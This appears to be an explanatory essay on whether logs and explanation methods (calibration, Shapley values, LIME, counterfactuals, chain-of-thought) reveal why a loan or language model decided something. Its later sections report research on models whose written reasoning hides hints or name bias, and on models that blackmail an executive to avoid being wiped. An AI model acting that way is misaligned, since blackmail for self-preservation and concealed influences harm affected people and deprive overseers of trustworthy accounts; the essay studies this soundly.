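Lenders can estimate the missing outcomes with a family of techniques called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that give some accepted applicants more weight, or extend the pattern among accepted applicants to the refused ones. The results depend on accepted applicants being a good guide to the others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data* instead uses differences between decision-makers, because a person refused by one loan officer might have received a loan from another. That works less well once a single model applies one rule to everybody. The bank could also approve a small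 random sample of the people its model would refuse and log the real outcomes, though it would lose some money.

### What a confidence score measures

The last field in the line is the score, 0.91. A simple classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a number $z$, and converts $z$ to a value between 0 and 1 with a formula such as $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $z$ is 2.31, the score is 0.91. Training pushes these scores towards the frequencies in past cases, but they may not match the frequencies in new ones.

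*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual definition of a calibrated model: among the predictions it makes with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Calibration describes a collection of predictions. If the bank's model is calibrated, about 91% of its refusals with a score of 0.91 are right, but the score can't show whether this applicant's refusal is one of them. The bank can't check the 91% figure from its log because refused applicants never get the chance to default, though it can check the scores on approvals.

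The standard measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. Someone sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band $B_m$, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A perfectly calibrated set of predictions scores 0. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to state a probability for each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained, of which the model solved nine.

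| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved | Gap | Gap × share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.513, allowing for rounding. Solving nine conjectures is impressive, but the stated probabilities implied about 54. The way the problems were chosen probably widened the gap, since a list of problems a model rates as promising will include many it has overrated. The scores were still useful for ranking. The model solved 24% of the 17 problems with a stated probability of at least 0.75, compared with 7% of the others.

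Conversely, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence score of 0.7 has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help identify the wrong answers. ECE also depends on the choice of confidence bands.

### Two kinds of confidence in language models

For a language model, the score in a log could be either of two quite different numbers. One is a token probability. The model assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer $y$ to the input $x$:

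$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. This is the probability of a piece of text, not the probability that the text is true. A correct answer can have a low score because there were many other ways to word it. The other number is stated confidence, which the model writes out, for example as "90%", when prompted to rate how sure it is.

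Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared two kinds of confidence score on five open models and four sets of questions. They measured the token probability of each answer while changing only the text in front of it. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The change of prompt also reversed which kind of confidence looked better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. A logged confidence of 0.73 is therefore hard to interpret unless the log also records how the number was obtained.

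*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tendency for models' stated confidence to cluster near the top of the scale regardless of how well they perform. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

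Larger models can be much better calibrated, but they vary. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did worse than several older models. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had an ECE of 0.086. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had an ECE of 0.053.

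Calibration also depends on the task. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that two models stated before and after solving a problem. Both had lower calibration error on trivia questions than on logic problems. On logic problems, the expected calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 after, so working through the problem seems to have made the model more confident without making its confidence more reliable.

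Models that state the same confidence can differ in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested several models on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84%. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89% and being right 97% of the time. Sánchez would rather have a "receipt" for each claim, a link to the document that supports it, but accepts that a receipt records the evidence for an answer and not why the model gave it.

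Organisations that buy a model will often have to measure its calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports for recent releases in nine model families. They also note that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant tends to make calibration worse, so figures for one version may not hold for the next. Measuring calibration requires only a confidence score for each answer, which a log supplies, and a judgement of whether the answer was right, which someone has to add.

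### The same score from two rules

Even if the bank does all this and its model is well calibrated, the scores could still come from quite different rules. Suppose the bank has records of 200 past borrowers, 100 of whom owed more than 10,000 euros. Of those heavy borrowers, 80 defaulted, as did 20 of the other 100. A model that uses only debt could predict default for every heavy borrower and repayment for everyone else, always with a confidence of 0.80, and it would be perfectly calibrated on these records.

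Now suppose that 100 of the same 200 people had missed a payment, and that 80 of them defaulted, as did 20 of the other 100. A model that uses only missed payments would be just as well calibrated and would also give every prediction a score of 0.80. The two sets of figures are compatible if, for example, 80 people had both heavy debts and a missed payment, and 65 of those 80 defaulted.

The applicant from 3 March owes 12,000 euros and has missed a payment. Either model would produce the line "refuse, 0.80", and the 0.80 would be accurate in both cases. But if the applicant paid off 5,000 euros and applied again, the model based on debts would approve the loan, while the one based on missed payments would refuse it again with the same confidence.

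## Why can the same log fit several explanations?

The bank could tell the debt model from the missed-payment model by checking other lines of its log. Of the 200 past borrowers, 40 had heavy debts or a missed payment but not both, and the two models would differ on all 40. Some logs contain no such borrowers, so they can't be used to distinguish the two models.

### Income or postcode

Suppose a small lender logs two facts about each applicant: whether their income is high or low, and whether their postcode is favourable, meaning that past borrowers there usually repaid. The lender works in a single town, where rents have separated people by income. All 500 high earners in the log live in favourable postcodes, and all 500 low earners live elsewhere. The lender approved every high earner and rejected every low earner.

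A model that approves applicants based only on high income would produce this log, and so would one that approves them based only on a favourable postcode.

| Income | Postcode | Lines in the log | Income model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Favourable | 500 | Approve | Approve |
| Low | Unfavourable | 500 | Refuse | Refuse |
| High | Unfavourable | 0 | Approve | Refuse |
| Low | Favourable | 0 | Refuse | Approve |

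The two models give the same output on all 1,000 lines and differ only on people who never applied. But a refused applicant who wants to know what to change needs to know which model the lender runs. A better-paid job would bring approval only under the income model, and moving house only under the postcode model. A regulator would also want to know, because a postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity.

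Two more rules fit the same log. The model might require both a high income and a favourable postcode, or it might accept either. In general, if $d$ yes-or-no facts always occur together, the log shows only 2 of the $2^d$ possible combinations, and a rule can give any output for the rest. That leaves $2^{2^d-2}$ rules that fit, which is 4 for two facts and 16,384 for four. Another million lines from the same town would not eliminate any of these rules, but one line about a high earner from an unfavourable postcode would eliminate half of them, because it would show the model's output for a new combination.

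Inputs rarely overlap this perfectly in real data. A lender would probably have a few high earners in poor areas, and their log entries would be more useful to an investigator than thousands of ordinary ones. But a real model has more than two inputs, and the log has to contain cases that separate each input's effect from the others'.

### Many good models for one set of data

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called the general problem the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories. Breiman's main example is choosing five of 30 variables for a regression, a formula that makes a prediction by adding weighted variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting formulas usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman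 gives three such formulas, which use almost entirely different variables. Three analysts could therefore each report a different list of the variables that matter, with equally good evidence.

Neural networks have the same problem. Breiman trained a small one 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data.

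Researchers now call the collection of nearly-best models the Rashomon set. If $L(h)$ is the average loss of model $h$, and $h^*$ is the best model in the family $\mathcal{H}$, the set is

$$R_\epsilon = \{\,h \in \mathcal{H} : L(h) \le L(h^*) + \epsilon\,\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the size of this set from the question of whether its members make different predictions for the same individual. The distinction matters for logs. Two models with equal accuracy may make their mistakes on different people, in which case a log of actual outputs can rule one of them out. A log therefore narrows the field more than the training data do. The income and postcode models both survive because they never differ on anyone in the log.

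Models that behave alike on familiar cases can differ on new ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports an experiment with 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. All of them scored about 75.9% on ordinary test images. The spread in their accuracy was 0.001 on those images but 0.024 on corrupted ones. In another experiment, two models for reading retinal scans performed alike until they received images from a type of camera not in their training data. The paper attributes such failures partly to a "lack of positivity", which means that the data lack the cases that would separate one rule from another, as in the extreme example of the lender's town.

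More recent work finds that explanations diverge as well. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a "Rashomon quartet" of four models that perform almost identically on an artificial dataset but have significantly different explanations. According to *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), Spieker and colleagues found the same effect in a more realistic task. They trained two families of models to predict actions in autonomous driving, and models with similar performance yielded significantly different explanations of the same predictions.

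### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem now provides a general proof of Pearl's claim that observations alone cannot settle what an intervention would do. It concerns structural causal models, which specify how each quantity in a system depends on its causes and on chance. As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) restates the result, observational data leave questions about interventions and counterfactuals open for almost all such models. Here "almost all" means that a model drawn at random from the space of possible models, using any smooth distribution, has zero probability of being an exception.

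Even experiments leave some questions open. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses a standard example with two coin flips, which can be adapted to lending. Suppose half of all applicants get a loan only if they apply online, the other half get one only if they apply on paper, and nobody can tell which half a person belongs to. Applicants choose a form at random, and in the log, 50% of those using each form got a loan. An experiment that moved everybody online would also produce an approval rate of 50%, as if the form made no difference, even though every applicant's result depends on it.

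Researchers can still draw causal conclusions from data, but the theorem means they need some assumption from outside the data. Ibeling and Icard prove that no amount of data can verify assumptions strong enough to support such conclusions in general.

Whatever causes poverty or default in the world, the figures that enter a machine-learning model cause its output, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. If the log also includes everything that affects the output, and every combination of inputs has occurred at least once, then the log is a complete lookup table, and anyone can read from it what the model would output if somebody changed the postcode field.

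The lender's log fits several explanations only because some combinations never occurred. Other logs omit something that affects the output, such as the system prompt in the Grok incident, and a reader may then attribute its effect to the users' questions. For most systems, a log also can't realistically cover every possible input. Four figures, each divided into ten bands, give 10,000 combinations, and the number of possible prompts for a language model has no practical limit.

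### When the log is enough

Someone who knows the form of the model can sometimes work out what it would do with combinations that never occurred. The simple classifier described earlier converts a weighted sum, $z$, to a score $p$. Anyone with the exact score can reverse that conversion:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = z = \beta + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

Each logged score then gives one linear equation. The unknowns are the $d$ weights and the constant $\beta$, so $d+1$ linearly independent equations are enough to find them. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) note in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that $d+1$ random inputs are enough with high probability.

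Suppose a model computes a score for refusal from income, in units of 10,000 euros, and the number of missed payments. Three lines of its log are enough:

| Income | Missed payments | Score | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 |

An extra 20,000 euros lowers $z$ by 1, so the weight on income is −0.5. One missed payment raises $z$ by 1, so the weight on missed payments is 1, and the constant must be 1.5. A reader can now calculate the score for any applicant without running the model.

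This works only if the reader already knows that the model has this form, which the log doesn't show. It also needs inputs that vary separately, and in the lender's town income and postcode don't. If a high income or a favourable postcode is coded as 1 and anything else as 0, the income model might use $z = 4 \times \text{income} - 2$ and the postcode model $z = 4 \times \text{postcode} - 2$. Both would then assign an approval score of 0.88 to the 500 people who got loans and 0.12 to the other 500. The scores fix the sum of the two weights at 4 but not how the model divides it between income and postcode, however many decimal places the lender stores.

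A legible model is a more useful exception, because nobody has to reconstruct it. Suppose the bank's version 4.2 were a scorecard that gives 2 points for an income under 35,000 euros, 3 for debts over 10,000, 1 for less than three years in the job and 3 for a missed payment, and the bank refused anyone with 5 or more points. The applicant from 3 March, with an income of 31,000 euros, debts of 12,000, two years in the job and one missed payment, has 9 points. Clearing the debts would lower the score to 6, which is still a refusal, but also earning 35,000 euros would lower it to 4, and the applicant would get the loan. If the log records the version and the inputs, anyone with the scorecard can work out the explanation.

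Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that for most problems with tabular data and uncertain outcomes, very simple models perform about as well as black boxes. The argument uses Breiman's discovery of the Rashomon effect, in which many different models perform about equally well on the same data. When outcomes are partly random, complicated models tend to fit the noise and do worse on new cases. Analysts therefore restrict themselves to simpler families, in which a larger share of the models perform about equally well. If there are many good models, some are likely to be close to a simple one.

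Rudin learned this while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, from data that included dispatchers' typed notes and records of cables from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, the kind of model in the example above. The power company's engineers could read the logistic models. Their comments helped Rudin's team find faults in the data and refine the problem, which improved accuracy.

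Breiman held the opposite view, that accuracy generally requires complexity. As evidence, he compared single decision trees, which a person can read, with "forests" of many trees that vote. On a dataset for recognising letters of the alphabet, the single tree was wrong 12.4% of the time and the forest 3.4%. Rudin replies that these trees came from CART, a 1984 method that builds a tree by rules of thumb without searching for the best one. She adds that computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

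Breiman's figures fit Rudin's account fairly well in places. The forest did much better on letters, which have a right answer. On a diabetes dataset, where outcomes are presumably much noisier, the errors were close, at 25.3% and 24.2%. But on a small set of glass samples, the forest's advantage was more than eight percentage points.

Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate in vision and language, so the case for legible models applies much better to loan scoring than to chatbots. Supposedly legible models can also make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's errors, according to a study cited in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022).

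### LIME and the need for a working model

For models that nobody can interpret directly, engineers often use methods that explain a single output after the model produces it. One popular method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), approximates a complicated model with a simple one for inputs similar to the one being explained.

The software starts with the applicant's figures and makes many altered copies, perhaps with a little more income or a different postcode. It runs each copy through the model and records the score. It then fits a linear formula to those scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original:

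$$\min_{a,\,b} \; \sum_{k} \pi_k \,\bigl(f(z_k) - a - b \cdot z_k\bigr)^2$$

Here $z_k$ is an altered copy, $f(z_k)$ is the model's score for it, and $\pi_k$ is its weight. The coefficients $b$ are the explanation. For the lender, a postcode coefficient near zero would be evidence for the income model.

LIME therefore works only if someone can still run the model, and the user must choose how to alter the copies and how much weight to give their resemblance to the original input. The alterations are random, and *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) cites research in which LIME produced qualitatively different explanations of the same prediction on different runs.

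### Shapley values for both models

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings according to what each member adds. In machine learning the features are the members, and the amount to divide is the difference between this output and the average output. Let $U$ be the set of $n$ features, and let $v(T)$ be the expected output when only the features in the set $T$ have this applicant's values. The share of feature $i$ is

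$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq U \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

With two features, this is the average of what income adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes after the postcode.

If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the lender's average output is 0.5 and the refused applicant's output is 0, which leaves −0.5 to divide between income and postcode. The split depends on how $v$ handles the features outside $T$.

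One option is to average over the people in the log who match the applicant on the features in $T$. Everyone with a low income was refused, so $v(\text{income}) = 0$. Everyone with an unfavourable postcode was refused, so $v(\text{postcode}) = 0$ as well. With both features in place the output is also 0. Income's share is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) = -0.25$$

and the postcode's share is the same. Every number in this calculation came from the log, which is identical for the two models, so the values are identical too. Janzing and colleagues use essentially this example to show that "conditional" Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model ignores.

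The other option is to set the features in $T$ to the applicant's values and draw the remaining ones from the log independently. Under the income model, a low income always leads to refusal, so $v(\text{income})$ is still 0. But an unfavourable postcode combined with a randomly drawn income leads to approval half the time, so $v(\text{postcode}) = 0.5$. The shares become

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0.5) = -0.5$$

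$$\phi_{\text{postcode}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) = 0$$

For the postcode model the two results swap.

| Version of Shapley value | Model | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Income | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Conditional | Postcode | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Interventional | Income | −0.5 | 0 |
| Interventional | Postcode | 0 | −0.5 |

The interventional values differ between the models, but computing them requires the output for a high earner with an unfavourable postcode. The log has no entry for such a person, so somebody has to run the model to get that output.

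Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one for explaining an algorithm. The inventors of SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, proposed the conditional version in 2017. They approximated it with the interventional version because the conditional one was hard to compute. Parts of the software were therefore already calculating what Janzing and colleagues consider correct, and their paper is partly a warning to people who were trying to "improve" the approximation.

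*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a drawback of each version. Conditional values require an additional model of how the features relate to each other, while interventional values depend on running the model with unrealistic inputs. A high earner in a poor area is only unusual, but a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job is impossible, and the model's output for such a person may reveal little about how it treats real applicants. The paper also describes a defence of giving credit to unused features, which is that they may carry information about the ones the model does use. Someone who suspects that income is acting as a proxy for postcode might want that information.

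Neither version accounts for effects outside the computer. Suppose the lender uses the postcode model, and people in this town tend to move to better areas when they get a raise. A raise would then eventually help a refused applicant, even though the model ignores income. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that includes such effects, but it requires information about how the features influence each other in the world, which neither the log nor the model contains.

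### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have altered the output. It is close to the information that the Court of Justice said could be sufficient in the Austrian credit case. In symbols, the task is to find

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

where $x$ is the applicant's data, $x'$ is a changed version, and $d$ measures the size of the change. Someone first decides which fields may change, since an applicant can't become younger, and how to compare changes of different kinds, such as a 5,000-euro raise and a move across town. A program then tries candidates, runs each through the model, and keeps the nearest one that flips the decision. For the refused applicant, the income model yields "a high income" and the postcode model "a favourable postcode". If the model accepts either, the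 applicant has two possible answers, and the choice of $d$ determines which one the program reports.

The log alone does support a weaker answer. The lender could truthfully tell the refused applicant that changing both their income and their postcode would have been enough. The nearest approved applicant in the log has both a high income and a favourable postcode, and all four rules that fit the log would approve a person like that. But under three of the four rules, the refused applicant would not have needed to change both.

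All these methods can reveal only behaviour that appears in the model's responses to the queries made. Researchers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model's builder can plant behaviour that no feasible number of queries will uncover.

### When the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy push the model towards denying a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

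The interviewees mostly cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each pushed for or against the outcome. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\,\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)\,|}{k}$$

If one method lists debts, missed payments and income as its top three features, and another lists missed payments, time in the job and debts, their feature agreement is 2/3. The team compared six methods on four real datasets and eight models, and found that they often disagreed across types of model and data. In a separate study, the team showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did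 not know how to resolve the conflict.

People usually defend the methods by saying that they answer different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this argument about the two versions of Shapley values. It says that interventional values suit debugging because they show how the output changes when someone forces a feature to a different value, while conditional values show how much a feature helps to predict the output in data like those already seen. The lender's example supports this defence, since −0.25 and −0.5 are both correct values for income under the income model. All but one of the 25 practitioners interviewed also accepted part of it. They said that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, though they still expected the ranking of the features to match.

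The defence doesn't explain why LIME can give different answers to the same question on different runs. It also doesn't help an engineer decide whether a particular explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model behaves. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that established tests of faithfulness typically need known correct attributions or artificial benchmarks, or look at a single model in isolation. The lender's two models are easy to check only because their rules are known in advance.

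*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley values say which version they computed. If the lender told the refused applicant that income and postcode each had a value of −0.25, the applicant might reasonably conclude that both had counted equally. Knowing that the values were conditional would at least warn them that the model may never have used one of the two.

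## Does a model's written reasoning explain what it did?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the bank used one to assess applications, its log could include this reasoning, which looks far more like an explanation than a pair of Shapley values does. For the applicant from 3 March, the entry might read: "Debts of 12,000 are high for an income of 31,000, and there is a missed payment. Refuse." An auditor might well accept this as the explanation and stop investigating.

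Researchers call a model's written reasoning a chain of thought. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so by the time it writes "refuse" in response to an application, its input includes both the application and its reasoning so far. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever tends to earn a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces text that helps the model get the answer right, whether or not that text describes how the model got there.

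In symbols, the model first draws a reasoning text $c$ given the input $x$, and then an answer $y$ given both:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

The last term includes $x$ because the model still has access to the application while it writes the answer. A detail such as the applicant's name can therefore affect the decision without appearing in the written reasoning.

How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies with the task. Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 86 by writing 3,760, then 282, then the total, 4,042. If someone changes the 282 to 292 and lets the model continue, the total will probably come out as 4,052, because the model is using the intermediate results it wrote. But if it writes three sentences about France before naming Paris as the capital, it would probably have named Paris without them. The text alone doesn't show whether the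 refusal depended on the bank's two sentences. Even if it did, those sentences could leave out whatever led the model to write them.

### Planting a hint

Checking whether a model's written reasoning leaves out an influence on its answer is hard when the influences are unknown. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* therefore added a known one. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to that answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The texts that left it out tended to be longer, so a detailed text was no more trustworthy. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing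 so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions on academic subjects. All the hints pointed to a wrong answer. The five hints that added text to the question changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. Young then used two methods to measure how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The first used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second counted reasoning as acknowledging the hint if it matched certain phrases, such as "professor said", and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

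| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question give this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

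The gap is largest in the professor's row. Almost every text seems to have mentioned the professor, but Sonnet judged that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. The others presumably noted the opinion and then gave an argument about chemistry or law as the reason for the answer. An auditor who searched a log for the word "professor" would therefore think the written reasoning explained the answers much better than an auditor who read the arguments would.

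With Sonnet as the judge, the models' scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion weights but scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, nearly double the figure in Anthropic's study. The higher rate is not evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model on the server may have changed. Young also cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Because the rate varies so much with the test and the type of hint, a bank cannot apply a single published figure to its own log.

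### Influences that work through the text

A model's written reasoning can omit a hint and still contribute to the model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any account in ordinary language has to compress a computation spread across a whole network, so an account that looks false may only be incomplete. They first reproduced the discouraging result, finding that in three fairly small models at least 80% of the texts failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. To test whether those texts had still contributed to the answers, they replaced each one with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many of their tests more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one test 60% did.

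They also drew many responses to the same question. If $n$ responses followed the hint and $m$ of them mentioned it, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses picked from the $n$ mentions it is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 10 of 100 responses mention the hint, the chance that at least one sampled response mentions it is 10% for a single response and about 84% for 16. With the professor hint, one of the three models got close to 90% at 16 responses, while the others stayed below 50%. With hints in tags or visual marks, extra responses barely raised the chance. Zaman and Srivastava interpret a steep rise as a sign that the model's texts are incomplete rather than unfaithful. That may be right about the model, but a log contains only one response, so in the example with 10 mentions in 100, nine out of ten log entries would omit the hint that changed the answer.

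In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced how a hint influences a model's written reasoning when the reasoning doesn't mention it. They found 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the suggested wrong answer. For each question, they picked one reasoning text that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, pasted in the first sentence of that text, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

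As Macar and colleagues pasted in more of the reasoning the model had written after seeing a hint, the model gave the hinted answer more often, although the hint itself was gone. The rise was usually gradual. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". The text was part of how the model reached its answer, but an auditor could check every line and find no false statement.

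The same paper applies the idea to hiring, where the stakes are closer to those of the bank. Qwen3-8B, a small model, read résumés for an IT job and decided whether to offer an interview. The researchers changed only the candidate's name, to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Reasoning texts virtually never mention such a bias. But certain sentences, such as those describing the candidate as overqualified, reliably made a refusal more likely, and the name affected how often different kinds of sentences appeared. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the effect of replacing a White man's name with a Black woman's, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The researchers generated 500 texts for each résumé and name, whereas a rejected candidate would have only one, with a plausible sentence about being overqualified.

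### One transcript out of many

*Thought Branches* mainly argues that a single reasoning text is a poor basis for any claim about causes. A model's wording is partly random, so the same prompt can lead to many different texts and sometimes to different decisions, but a log contains only the text and decision that occurred.

The researchers tested this on a well-known scenario in which a model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. Their written reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Anyone who read that in a log would probably conclude that the motive was self-preservation.

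Macar and colleagues collected 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four models. For each sentence in a transcript, they cut the transcript off just before that sentence and had the model write 100 new continuations. If blackmail becomes much rarer when the sentence is gone, the sentence mattered. This method builds on *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 paper by Bogdan and colleagues, which also measured the importance of reasoning steps by resampling.

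The snag is that a model will often write the same idea again a few lines later. The researchers therefore kept resampling whenever the idea came back, and counted how many attempts it took to get rid of it. They call this count the sentence's resilience. To measure the effect, they used only continuations in which the idea never returned, and compared the outcomes with those when the sentence was present:

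$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{a} P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Here $a$ runs over six kinds of response, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. $P$ is the probability distribution over these responses without the idea, and $Q$ is the distribution with the original sentence in place. The measure is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are identical.

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Their effect was between about 0.001 and 0.003. For scale, with only two possible responses, raising the chance of blackmail from 50% to 53% would give an effect of about 0.002. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email to Kyle about his affair, had larger effects. The simpler measure, which ignored ideas that came back, made all kinds of sentence look about equally important.

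This is good evidence against taking the stated motive at face value, but weaker evidence about the real motive. The researchers describe it as a null finding and accept that the model's internal processing may not match its text. The threat of being wiped could influence the model even if no sentence mentions survival, which experiments that change the prompt could test. There may also be a selection effect, because continuations that never mention survival again could differ from the rest in other ways.

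The effect of altering a model's written reasoning also depends on how researchers alter it. Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other transcripts had almost no effect. Sentences that the model itself generated at the point of insertion had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped the blackmail altogether. Some earlier studies relied on handwritten changes, so they may have underestimated how much models depend on what they write.

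This takes a lot of computing. A 50-sentence transcript needs 5,000 continuations, and tracking ideas that reappear takes more. The method also requires access to the model itself.

### Why people still read it

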